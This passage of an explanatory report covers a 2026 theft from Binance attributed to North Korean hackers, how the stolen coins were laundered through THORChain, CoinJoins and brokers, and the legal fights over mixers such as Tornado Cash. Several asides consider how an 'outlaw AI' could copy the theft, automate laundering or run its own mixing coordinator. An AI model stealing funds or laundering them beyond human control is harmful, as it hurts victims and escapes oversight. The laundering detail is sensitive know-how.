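| Ethereum | $3.79 billion | About 200,600 ether, plus 185 other tokens |
| Bitcoin | $1.47 billion | 18,270 bitcoin |
| TRON | $628 million | About 613 million USDT, a dollar stablecoin |
| XRP Ledger | $296 million | About 233 million XRP |
| Solana | $96 million | About 970,000 SOL |
| Arbitrum, Optimism and Base | $39 million | Various, including about 75 million ARB |
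| Avalanche | $28 million | Various |
| Polygon | $10 million | Various |

These add up to $6.36 billion. Binance's own figure is $6.34 billion, while Elliptic counts $6.43 billion on eleven blockchains.

Binance received an internal alert after the first large transfers, at about the time the bitcoin was leaving, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian summary of Binance's report. More than 90% of the money therefore left at about the same time as the alert or after it. Staff had a few minutes to understand the problem and shut down wallets on several blockchains, so an alarm that relied on a human response was too slow for this theft.

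### Why the transfers continued after Binance stopped withdrawals

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the hackers were still taking coins almost four hours after the theft began. A feature that Ethereum added in May 2025 made this possible.

Before then, the owner of an ordinary Ethereum address had to sign every payment from it separately. The new feature, EIP-7702, lets the owner sign an authorisation that attaches a smart contract to the address. The contract can then spend from the address, which is useful for combining several payments into one transaction, for example. The authorisation specifies only the contract, the blockchain and the current value of a counter that Ethereum keeps for each address, not a recipient or an amount. It is closer to a power of attorney than to a cheque for a fixed sum, and it lasts until the owner replaces it.

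The hackers got Binance's signing service to authorise their own contract for the Binance 14 address. An authorisation had to match the address's counter exactly, and the counter kept advancing because the address was busy. The hackers therefore submitted 50 authorisations for successive counter values. One matched, and the network ignored the rest.

Suspending withdrawals stops an exchange's own systems from sending out coins, but it has no effect on a permission already on the blockchain. Coins also kept arriving at Binance 14, since an exchange cannot prevent people from sending coins to an address they already have. The hackers collected these deposits several times during the evening without needing another signature from Binance.

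Binance could end this only by signing a new authorisation that detached the contract. It had no procedure for this, so its staff had to work one out during the theft. They revoked the permission at 00:10 on 30 October, almost four hours after the hackers obtained it. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,962 ether worth about $6.6 million, had gone through 14 minutes earlier.

The delay was expensive, but most of the money had already gone. Of the $3.79 billion that left on Ethereum, about $2.5 billion went in the first sweep of Binance 14. Another $174 million came from a second wallet, Binance 16, by ordinary transfer. Most of the remaining $1.1 billion or so was $823 million in USDC, which the hackers took from another Binance wallet that Binance 14 had permission to control. Even if all of that $1.1 billion was taken after the first sweep, revoking the permission immediately would have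 saved less than a fifth of the total.

The hackers did not need the Ethereum feature to rob Binance either. They emptied wallets on the other nine blockchains with ordinary signed transfers. Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* concludes that they used the delegation mainly for convenience, because they could already get signatures from Binance 14's key. The delegation also cannot explain the transfers on Avalanche and Polygon, which began around 23:05, three hours into the theft. Either the hackers could still get signatures from Binance at that point, or they had obtained some earlier and held them back.

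### How well does the evidence support Binance's account?

Anyone can check the theft on the public ledgers. TRM and Elliptic reconstructed it separately and agree on the main events. Events inside Binance between June and October are much harder for outsiders to check, and most of the account of them comes from Binance. The company says it has brought in independent security firms and that its findings are still open to independent review.

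Binance's explanation has already become more complicated. Its *Security Incident Update*, published early on 30 October, suggested that the hackers had got in through one engineer's laptop. Later that day Binance reported other points of entry, and the November report describes three compromised engineers. These accounts are consistent, since the first engineer's credentials did play a part, but the laptop was only one step in a longer operation. Further investigation could change the explanation again.

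Blockchain records support Binance's central claim that the hackers used its signing system. TRM points out that tricking somebody could have produced a single bad authorisation on Ethereum, but would not explain the signed transfers on nine other blockchains. Elliptic adds that a leak of the key to the Binance 14 wallet would not explain the losses from Binance 16, which has a separate key.

It is harder to be sure that no key leaked. TRM thinks the hackers prepared 50 authorisations because they had access for only a limited time or had to go through a system that handled signing requests. Somebody with the key could have signed a new authorisation whenever the counter changed. But the counter was advancing so quickly that even a thief with the key might have prepared spares. The simplest explanation is still that the hackers controlled the signing service, since otherwise they would have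 had to steal keys for wallets on ten blockchains.

### How Binance covered the loss

Binance promised on 30 October to cover all the losses with its emergency fund and the company's own money. By 3 November it had replaced 98% of the missing coins. It planned to buy the rest later because some of them trade too thinly for large purchases.

The Block's *Binance: Security Incident Response and Market Resilience*, which is favourable to the company, gives the fullest figures. Binance held $134.6 billion in reserves after the theft, excluding its own token, BNB. It had lost a little over 4% of its reserves and did not need a loan or new investors. On 31 October it held 100.04% of the bitcoin and 100.00% of the USDT that it owed customers.

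Those ratios come from Binance's proof of reserves, a published comparison of the coins an exchange controls with its customers' balances. They are good evidence that Binance replaced the coins, but they do not show how much of its profit or other assets it used to do so, and they may leave out debts to people who are not customers. Because Binance is a private company, outsiders cannot tell how close a $6.3 billion loss came to exhausting its own money.

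The Block also compares the theft with a fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025, which cut the value of Binance's reserves by $13.4 billion in one day. This comparison understates the theft, because when the price of bitcoin falls, the value of what Binance owes its customers falls too. A theft reduces what Binance has without reducing what it owes, so the company must cover the loss.

Customers' behaviour once they could withdraw their money is better evidence of Binance's strength. Binance began reopening withdrawals on 1 November, and in the first nine and a half hours customers withdrew $4.65 billion and deposited about $1 billion, a net outflow of about 2% of its assets. By 3 November, deposits exceeded withdrawals. Bitget, which lost far less in September, had taken about four days to reopen bitcoin withdrawals and eight to restore everything.

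Whether an exchange survives a theft depends more on how large the loss is compared with its resources than on the amount stolen. DMM Bitcoin closed after losing $308 million. WazirX lost $235 million, close to half of its reserves. Binance lost 20 times as much as DMM and reopened within days. Exchanges large enough to suffer very large thefts can therefore survive them.

### The two thefts compared

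| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the hackers emptied | One cold wallet | Hot wallets on ten blockchains |
| Who or what signed | Several employees, including the chief executive | An automatic signing service |
| What the hackers controlled | The page that described the transaction | The requests that reached the signing service |
| First known break-in | Laptop of a supplier's developer | Laptop of a Binance engineer |
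| Time from break-in to theft | 17 days | Four to five months |
| Length of the theft | Minutes | About 20 minutes for most of the money, almost four hours in all |
| Share of assets lost | About 7% | A little over 4% |
| Who paid | Bybit, with help from loans | Binance, without loans |

Binance took longer to rob than Bybit, but the gap is smaller than it looks in the table. The June break-in gave the hackers information but no lasting access. Once they controlled the wallet engineers' computers, they needed only nine days. Bybit's 17 days is also a minimum, because it leaves out the time the hackers spent approaching the Safe developer.

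The two exchanges need different defences. Bybit's cold wallet made few transfers, so its staff could have spent an hour checking each one on separate equipment. The Binance 14 wallet makes too many transfers for that, so it needs automatic protection, most obviously a limit on how much can leave in a given time.

Binance's own figures give a rough idea of where to set a withdrawal limit. Customers withdrew about $490 million an hour when the exchange reopened, which was probably an unusually busy period. A limit of $1 billion an hour would have allowed about twice that rate, but would have let out only about $330 million in the 20 minutes when the hackers took most of the $6.3 billion.

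Such a limit works only if the hackers cannot change it from an engineer's computer. It also would not have stopped the authorisation for Binance 14, which did not specify an amount. TRM therefore recommends that exchanges refuse to sign any unexpected authorisation of this kind. It also recommends a tested procedure for revoking permissions and separate signing systems for different blockchains, so that a thief who breaks into one system cannot take the funds on other blockchains.

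Binance says it has closed the routes the hackers used, rebuilt the affected systems, tightened control of employees' devices and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. These changes should make the same attack harder, but if the software only warns staff, it will not solve the problem Binance had at 20:20, when the alert had come but the bitcoin was already leaving.

The final stage of either theft would probably be the easiest for an outlaw AI to copy. The contract that emptied Binance 14 had only about 130 lines of code. Simone Imbrescia of the security firm Immunefi said in The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026) that the hard part can be getting access to a system powerful enough to make simple code devastating. The Binance thieves got that access by posing as a recruiter and a chief executive in live interviews, then moving unnoticed between employees'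 computers. Unlike the Drift theft, neither theft is known to have required anyone to meet a victim in person.

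## How is stolen cryptocurrency laundered, and how fast?

The hackers who robbed Binance held the coins at addresses that anyone could look up, and the FBI published a list of those addresses two days later. Laundering turns such coins into money that people will accept without knowing where it came from. It involves converting one coin into another and cashing out, which means selling coins for bank money or banknotes. Converting needs only software and a swap service, and the Bybit hackers did it at about $46 million a day. Cashing out needs brokers, and the Bybit hackers seem to have cashed out an average of only about $7 million a day.

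### What each stage achieves

The MSMT describes a typical sequence of nine steps, some of which repeat earlier ones. With the splitting that goes on throughout, they come down to six stages:

| Stage | What the thieves gain | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping tokens for ether or bitcoin | No issuer can freeze the coins | The swap appears on a public ledger |
| Splitting across many addresses | Blocking one address stops very little | Software can follow every branch |
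| Swapping across blockchains | Tracers must search several ledgers, and the coins reach Bitcoin, where mixing is easier | Amounts and times match on both ledgers |
| Mixing | The ledger no longer shows which payment out belongs to which payment in | The amount that went in, and when |
| Waiting | Attention fades and brokers have time to find buyers | The price may fall |
| Selling to brokers | Cash or bank money | The broker knows the seller, and an issuer may freeze the coins |

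Thieves only need to hurry when swapping out of tokens that can be frozen. The hackers took about 200,600 ether directly from Binance, but CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026) reports that they held 602,402 ether. Most of the difference, worth roughly $900 million at the time, probably came from swapping other stolen tokens. The ether then barely moved for over two weeks before 17 November, so the hackers must have made those swaps within about five days of the theft. That is at least $180 million a day, far faster than they have moved the money since.

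The launderers also split the coins early, using more than 20,000 wallets and making at least 65,000 transactions within a week, or about one transaction every ten seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers made memecoins to launder stolen crypto*. Software must have done most of this. Elliptic's later count was only somewhat higher, at 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions on at least 16 blockchains, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*.

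Some methods only delay tracers. In early November the launderers created six joke tokens on the NEAR blockchain. One set of wallets bought the tokens with stolen coins, and another set sold them and collected the coins, so the stolen money never passed directly between the two sets. Elliptic could still follow the trades, and only about $430,000 was laundered this way, according to The Block's *Binance hack launderers mint homemade Elon Musk, animal memecoins* (2026). Launderers had moved about $24 million through a similar token after the Bybit theft.

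A thief who has not prepared for laundering may get almost nothing. The developer who took $62.5 million from the game Munchables in 2024 had the coins on a small blockchain called Blast. The MSMT found that independent bridges would carry at most 3 ether at a time from there, while Blast's own bridge had a 14-day wait. Moving all of the roughly 17,400 ether through the independent bridges would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The developer cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. An outlaw AI good at breaking into systems could end up in the same position if it had not planned how to launder the proceeds.

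### How THORChain works

THORChain lets people swap ether for bitcoin without using an exchange company. About 100 computers in many countries run it, according to one of its founders. Together they control an address on each blockchain that THORChain serves. These addresses hold pools of coins, which investors deposit in return for a share of the fees.

To swap ten ether for bitcoin, a user sends it to THORChain's Ethereum address with a note giving a Bitcoin address. The computers detect the deposit and calculate a price from the amounts in the pools. They then jointly sign a payment from THORChain's bitcoin to the user's address, which no computer can do alone. Unlike a typical bridge, THORChain pays out actual bitcoin, which the user can still spend if THORChain later closes.

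These swaps hide very little, because the ether arrives on one public ledger, the bitcoin leaves on another, and THORChain's own public records connect the two. The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* quotes one THORChain co-founder, who calls himself JP Thor, using this as a defence: "It's not laundering if you can track where it went!!!" But the swaps still help thieves by moving the money to Bitcoin, where they can mix large sums. Elliptic found that launderers mixed some of the Binance money within hours of swapping it.

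Global Ledger (2026), a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted over $2 billion of stolen funds moving through bridges in 2025. This was about half of the losses it recorded, and more than three times what went through mixers and other privacy services. The Bybit theft may account for much of that $2 billion, so the figure is weak evidence of what thieves generally prefer.

### How CoinJoin works

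A CoinJoin is a Bitcoin transaction that several people build together. For example, ten people each pay in one bitcoin, and ten new addresses each receive one bitcoin. Each participant signs only after checking that the transaction pays their own new address. The ledger records all the payments in and out but does not pair them up, so an outsider trying to follow one person's coin has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right new address.

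A CoinJoin needs a coordinator to bring the participants together. The coordinator never holds the coins, unlike the operator of a traditional mixer, who takes them in and could steal them or surrender them to the police. A pseudonymous coordinator called Kruw, who serves users of the Wasabi Wallet program, organised the CoinJoins that Elliptic identified in the Binance case, according to The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026).

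Tracers can still see that stolen coins entered a CoinJoin, how many there were, and when. The mixing also hides the coins less well as the thieves' share increases. If *m* of the *N* equal outputs belong to the thieves, a randomly chosen output is theirs with probability *m*/*N*. A thief who owns one output in a hundred is well hidden, but if thieves own sixty, most of the outputs are stolen and a cautious exchange may refuse them all.

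Traditional mixers have the same problem with very large sums. Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* cites an investigator who said the thief who robbed the exchange FTX got some of his own coins back from a mixer called Sinbad because he had put in more than it could handle. Mixing $2 billion is therefore much harder than mixing $2 million, even if the percentage fee is the same.

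### Selling the coins

Cashing out was once quick and nearly anonymous. In September 2020 North Korean hackers stole about $5.4 million from Eterbase, a small Slovakian exchange. Several hours later they opened at least two dozen accounts at Binance, where they needed only an email address and could start trading within nine minutes, according to Berwick and Wilson's *How crypto giant Binance became a hub for hackers*. Binance began requiring all users to prove their identity in August 2021. By 2022 the hackers were using exchanges in eastern Europe and Asia that mostly ignored police requests, and by 2025 they relied increasingly on Chinese and other underground brokers in Southeast Asia, according to 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026).

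An over-the-counter broker takes the coins and pays out yuan or another currency. Brokers may buy the coins at a discount or charge a commission. They often use mirror payments, in which they receive coins in one place and pay out money already held in another, so no bank transfer connects the two sides of the deal.

The hackers usually pay these brokers in USDT, so Tether can once again freeze the money after it has spent weeks or months in coins that nobody can freeze.

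Owen and També (2026), in *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, explain that outsiders sometimes take over the laundering by buying the stolen coins at a discount and then moving them at their own risk. North Korea has then been paid, even though the coins are still moving across the ledger. After the Bybit theft, TraderTraitor used Chinese organised-crime groups, whose members worked around the clock.

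The ledger does not record such a sale, so investigators have to infer it. They look for stolen coins mixing with the proceeds of investment scams, or for a change in the devices used to log in to exchange accounts. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, noticed that the Binance mixing was increasingly happening at particular hours of the day. He told CoinDesk that this might mean launderers in China were taking over, but UA.News reports that he did not consider the timing conclusive. He thought the North Korean hackers probably still controlled most of the money on 20 November.

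Selling stolen coins takes many people and a lot of patience. Exchange employees told Owen and També that launderers often use accounts in the names of Filipinos, Indonesians or Chinese who have lent or sold their identities. One woman in the Philippines was paid to pass an exchange's identity check, then pressed the exchange to release frozen money. Customers like her may send 50 to 70 messages about a delayed payment. Investigators said such people usually want to quit once they learn they are working for North Korea.

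### Huione's two businesses

Two businesses shared the name of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and press reports often confused them. One was Huione Pay, a payment company with branches across Cambodia where customers could exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. FinCEN found that it had received at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts, including those from DMM Bitcoin and Atomic Wallet. According to the MSMT, a North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau regularly met at least one Huione Pay official, and officials there knew of the connection.

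Huione Guarantee was a Telegram marketplace where launderers advertised to criminals. Its staff held the buyer's money until both sides had done what they promised, so people who had no reason to trust each other could do business. Elliptic traced some of the coins stolen from WazirX to private deals on Huione Guarantee and a rival, Xinbi Guarantee.

Telegram removed Huione Guarantee in May 2025, and Cambodia's central bank announced the liquidation of Huione Pay that December. But North Korea was only one customer of a much larger market, which mainly served online scammers.

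Money from these networks also reached ordinary exchanges. An investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), summarised in CoinGeek's *Crypto’s role in pig butchering scams laid bare in new ICIJ report*, found that customer accounts at Binance received at least $408 million from Huione Group in the year to July 2025. It also found that Binance received another $900 million from a different platform that North Korean hackers were using. Much of this money probably had nothing to do with North Korea, but Binance, which lost $6.3 billion in 2026, may earlier have helped thieves cash out coins stolen from other victims.

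### How fast did the money move?

Bybit's Ben Zhou said on 20 March 2025, 27 days after the theft, that about 86% of the stolen ether had been converted to bitcoin. The table compares this with the other published amounts.

| Theft | What happened to the money | Amount | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | Ether became bitcoin | About $1.25 billion | 27 days | $46 million |
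| Bybit | Coins became cash | About $1.46 billion | Up to seven months | About $7 million |
| Bitget | Bitcoin went through mixing | $161 million | 11 days | $15 million |
| Binance | Various coins became bitcoin | $175 million | First 8½ days | $21 million |
| Binance | Coins went through THORChain | Over $600 million | 28 days | $21 million |
| Binance | Bitcoin went through CoinJoins | $193 million | 20–26 November | $32 million |

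The cash figure for Bybit is the least certain. It comes from the MSMT, which cites one member government's claim that all the money had "likely been cashed out" by September 2025. The brokers the MSMT describes handled much less. One in Hong Kong cashed out over $100 million by April, and one in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, only part of it from Bybit. Together that is at most about 11% of the theft. However, the tracing company ZeroShadow counted $1 billion of Bybit money laundered in four months, or about $8 million a day, which makes the MSMT's timetable plausible. If the hackers finished before September, they averaged more than $7 million a day.

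The Bitget launderers waited longer, and began mixing the bitcoin on 6 November, six weeks after the theft. They mixed 2,267 bitcoin in 11 days. Only about 35 bitcoin remained in the original wallets, according to CoinGape.

EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that Elliptic had traced $175 million of the stolen Binance money into bitcoin by 7 November. Around then, the hackers still held $3.13 billion in wallets linked to the theft. By 20 November they held $2.35 billion, though falling cryptocurrency prices accounted for part of the $780 million drop. They had still not moved the bitcoin they took directly from Binance.

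The figures for flows through THORChain and CoinJoin come from the report Reuters published on 26 November. CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain* adds them to get $942 million, but warns that this total counts some money more than once. Some money may have gone through THORChain repeatedly, and money that launderers swapped there and then mixed appears in both figures. Elliptic had already seen them swap and then mix about $70 million.

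These Binance figures don't measure how much of the money was cashed out. Elliptic thought very little of it had been cashed out by 20 November, three weeks after the theft.

### What limits the speed?

Fees are not a serious obstacle to converting coins. The Straits Times reported that TRM Labs estimated THORChain had earned as much as $1 million from swaps of the Binance money. That is less than 0.2% of $600 million.

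The size of the pools matters more. In a common type of pool that already holds an amount *X* of a coin, someone who swaps in *x* more of it loses a fraction *x*/(*X* + *x*) compared with the starting price. If the pool holds $20 million of the coin, swapping in $1 million costs nearly 5%, while swapping in $10,000 costs about 0.05%. Other traders bring the price back into line between swaps, so spreading a sale over days brings in more than selling quickly. THORChain uses a somewhat different formula, but it also charges more for large swaps.

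Even so, a lack of liquidity probably isn't holding back the Binance hackers. About 95% of the Bybit money passed through decentralised services, so those markets could absorb roughly $46 million a day in early 2025. The Binance hackers had far more to convert, but they averaged less than half that through THORChain. The pools may have shrunk, or more services may now refuse the coins.

The hackers' behaviour in mid-November suggests that they were choosing to wait. On 17 November they moved 74,880 ether, worth about $137 million, in three hours. CoinGape reported that all of it was swapped for bitcoin through THORChain. But Elliptic found that five wallets had sent out 488,000 ether by 20 November and only about $70 million of it had been swapped for bitcoin. Most of the rest was sitting in new addresses, where the hackers could have swapped it at any time.

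The dates also suggest that the same people handled both hauls, one after the other, although the timing could be a coincidence. The Bitget bitcoin was almost gone by 17 November, and The Block reports that about 90% of the Binance mixing up to 20 November had happened since then. Chainalysis had already found that the two groups of thieves mixed their coins together. The CoinJoins could evidently handle more than the Bitget launderers put through them, because the daily amount roughly doubled when the Binance money arrived.

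North Korea's hackers have long waited to launder some of what they steal. In 2022 they still had $170 million of unlaundered coins from thefts going back to 2017, according to 38 North. But waiting can cost them far more than any fee. Bitcoin fell from about $80,500 at the time of the Binance theft to about $64,500 around 20 November, which cut the value of the bitcoin they had left untouched by nearly $300 million. They will gain from waiting if the price rises again, so they are in effect speculating with most of the money.

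Brokers seem to be the main limit on cashing out. The Bybit hackers could turn ether into bitcoin at least six times as fast as they apparently turned coins into cash. The Hong Kong broker handled $100 million by April 2025, or between $1.5 million and $2.6 million a day. At that rate, three to five such brokers could have cashed out the whole theft by September. The MSMT thinks the hackers probably had to bring in more North Koreans abroad and more outside brokers than for smaller thefts, particularly in Russia.

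Brokers and launderers also sell in small lots. One exchange employee told Owen and També that North Koreans can sell stablecoins to individuals in lots of about $7,000, which may be too small to trigger a bank's checks. ZeroShadow found launderers splitting payments into amounts as low as $30,000, so that they would lose little if a payment were frozen. At $30,000 each, the Bybit money would have required nearly 49,000 payments. Software can send that many, but brokers must find enough buyers with cash and enough bank accounts to receive it.

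Thieves probably lose more to discounts than to swap fees. If brokers paid 10% below the market price, for example, the Bybit hackers would have lost $146 million. A bigger discount might attract more brokers and speed up the sale, so the thieves can to some extent choose between getting their money sooner and getting more of it.

Cashing out the $2.35 billion left in the Binance hackers' wallets on 20 November would take about 11 months at $7 million a day. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs also expects the laundering to take months or even years. An outlaw AI could automate the swaps and wait indefinitely, but it would need the same brokers to get cash, unless it could pay for what it wanted directly in cryptocurrency.

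## Can governments close the mixers and swap services?

Governments have closed several mixers and swap services run by a company or a few individuals. They have had less success with services that have no owner. The US Treasury sanctioned one such program, Tornado Cash, in 2022 but lifted the sanctions in 2025 after losing in court. In 2026 the FBI asked the operators of THORChain to block the Binance hackers, and THORChain replied that it does not censor transactions. An outlaw AI could use such services without human help.

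| Who runs the service | Examples | What officials can act against |
|---|---|---|
| A company or a few people | Blender, Sinbad, Bitcoin Fog, eXch, Samourai Wallet | The owners, their servers and any coins they hold |
| A large group of operators | THORChain | Each operator, in whatever country they live |
| Nobody | Tornado Cash's pools | The developers, websites and users, but not the program |

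### Mixers with an owner

The United States first sanctioned a mixer, Blender, on 6 May 2022. According to the U.S. Treasury, Blender had processed over $20.5 million from the Ronin theft, or about 3% of the amount stolen. The sanctions left its operators free to start again. A similar mixer, Sinbad, opened within months, and tracers suspected that the same people ran it. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023, and in January 2025 American prosecutors charged three Russians over the two mixers.

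Prosecutors can also win these cases when the operator denies everything. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The judges accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service as reliable enough.

The swap service eXch, which did not ask customers for identification, handled some of the money stolen from Bybit. It announced in April 2025 that it would close. At the end of that month, German police seized its servers and cryptocurrency worth €34 million.

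Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixing service. Their server coordinated the mixing, but they never held customers' coins. Both still pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill received four.

Their arrests in April 2024 also led the company behind Wasabi Wallet to stop coordinating CoinJoins that June, but independent coordinators replaced it. One of them, Kruw, had coordinated the mixing of $342 million from the Binance theft by late November 2026, according to CryptoPotato. Running a coordinator takes little more than a server and free software, so an outlaw AI could run its own, but it would still have to attract enough law-abiding users to hide among.

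### How Tornado Cash works

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers launched the mixer Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), an appeals court ruling on the sanctions against Tornado Cash, describes the mixer in detail.

Suppose a user wants to mix 100 ether. They send it to a smart contract that accepts only deposits of exactly 100 ether, and their software keeps a secret number. Later they ask the contract to pay 100 ether to a new address. Publishing the secret would connect the withdrawal to the deposit, so the software instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof, makes sure nobody has already withdrawn that deposit, and pays.

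Like a CoinJoin, this hides a user only if enough other people take part. The new address also needs ether to pay the withdrawal's transaction fee, and sending it ether from the old address would link the two. Users can avoid this by using relayers, who pay the fee for them and deduct it, plus a charge, from the withdrawal.

At first, Tornado Cash's developers could change its pool contracts. They gave up that power in 2020 through a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter the pools or switch them off. Other parts of Tornado Cash, such as the register of relayers, could still be changed.

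### What the sanctions did

The U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million from the Ronin theft and $96 million from Harmony (U.S. Treasury 2022). The $7 billion appears to be close to the total ever deposited there, so it must include a lot of lawful money. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering. But North Korea relied heavily on Tornado Cash, laundering about three-quarters of the Ronin money and nearly all of the Harmony money through it, by the Treasury's figures.

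The sanctions prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash's pools. Daily deposits fell by about 83%, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Ethermine, a large group of computers then adding blocks to Ethereum, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions. Other computers still processed them, and users who could no longer reach the website could send instructions directly to the contracts. Between 9 August and 1 October, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million.

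That is about $1.2 million a day. At that rate, depositing the $455 million from Ronin would have taken more than a year, even if nobody else had used the pools. With no other users, mixing would have hidden nothing. Fear of prosecution wouldn't deter an outlaw AI from using a sanctioned mixer, but if law-abiding users had left, it too would have too few other deposits to hide a large sum among.

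*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash activity on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. The pools for large deposits emptied first, and the decline in activity lasted even after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The data cover only about three months after that, so a slower recovery remains possible.

The sanctions' effect on North Korea is much less clear. Before they were imposed, the share of its hackers' stolen cryptocurrency that went through mixers rose from 21% in 2019 to 42% in 2020 and more than 65% in 2021, according to figures Willett quotes. Afterwards the hackers made heavy use of Sinbad. When Sinbad closed, they went back to Tornado Cash, and United Nations experts reported that they laundered $147.5 million through it in March 2024 alone. The sanctions were still in force, so they evidently hadn't made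 the mixer useless for laundering a large haul.

The hackers used Tornado Cash on a smaller scale in 2026. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that TRM Labs traced the money that paid for the preparations at Binance to three small withdrawals from the mixer. The hackers have mixed much larger sums through CoinJoins on Bitcoin. Sanctions can't directly explain that choice, since Americans had been free to use Tornado Cash for 19 months. Bitcoin's larger markets may explain it better.

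### Is unchangeable code property?

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort so that Russian hackers couldn't trace the donation to him. A district court sided with the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

The main law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools, and Willett noted that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their coins.

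The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which represents a standing offer to anyone who puts in money. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it, whereas a contract with the pools would have no second party. He also rejected the idea that the pools were a service, because a service involves human effort and he saw the pools as a tool that people use.

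The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts, much as a patent holder profits from an invention. Willett answered that a patent, unlike the contracts, has an owner, and that the fees came from the optional register of relayers, not from the pools.

This is a persuasive reading of a law that Congress passed in 1977, but it lets developers protect a mixer from sanctions by giving up control of it, even if thieves then use it and nobody can stop them. Willett acknowledged the problem and said that Congress would have to fix it. The ruling covers only the unchangeable contracts, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as a whole was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction.

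### The delisting and the case against Roman Storm

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, though it could have tried to keep sanctions on the changeable parts. It said it had reviewed the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

OFAC (2025) kept Semenov on the sanctions list when it removed Tornado Cash. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Whirlwind of Change* that the sanctions on Blender and Sinbad also continued, as did the criminal cases. A Dutch court had already convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed.

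In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The laundering charge covered more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency, including the Ronin money.

In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm that October on the two undecided charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm was then free on bail and had asked the judge to overturn his one conviction for lack of evidence.

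Storm says the government is punishing him for writing code that he doesn't control. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* reports that he also cites a memo in which the Justice Department promised not to pursue mixers for what their users do. Prosecutors say he knowingly helped criminals and kept operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions began. He is right that nobody could control the pools after 2020, but that leaves open what he did with the parts that people still ran and what he knew about the customers.

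The pools will keep working whatever happens to Storm, though a conviction could discourage people from building or promoting new mixers.

### Who is responsible for THORChain?

Unlike Tornado Cash, THORChain needs people to keep running it. Its roughly 100 operators jointly sign every payment, and they can stop. The argument in 2026 was about whether they should stop signing payments of stolen money.

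After the Bitget theft in September, Bitget and the security firm SlowMist asked THORChain to refuse the thieves' addresses. THORChain declined, saying it was "decentralized and permissionless", and asked whether anyone would expect Bitcoin, Ethereum or BNB Chain to halt for stolen funds. But BNB Chain's operators did halt it in 2022 after a $600 million hack, which kept the attacker from getting most of the money out, as Protos points out in *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack*.

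Critics also noted that THORChain had halted trading in May, when hackers stole about $10 million from THORChain itself. Its defenders replied that the halt protected the whole system and did not single out the hacker. The two do differ, because halting all trading takes only an agreement to stop, while blocking thieves requires someone to keep deciding which coins are stolen. But the halt shows that the operators have more control than the comparison with Bitcoin suggests.

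They also earn money from the swaps. THORChain handled $678 million in the two days after the Bitget theft, compared with $20 million to $60 million a day in the week before, and its gross income for the two days was almost $1.2 million. Not all of that volume was stolen, since it exceeds Bitget's entire loss, but the theft clearly increased THORChain's income.

On 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published 628 addresses and urged THORChain's operators, among others, to block transactions connected with them. Chad Barraford, a THORChain co-founder, replied that the operators had no information that wasn't already public, but did not say whether they would block anything, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026).

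That same day THORChain paused most trading for a different reason. A disruption on Ethereum had made it refund a deposit of 10 ether twice, a mistake worth about $22,000. Chainalysis observed that the pause also stopped the hackers.

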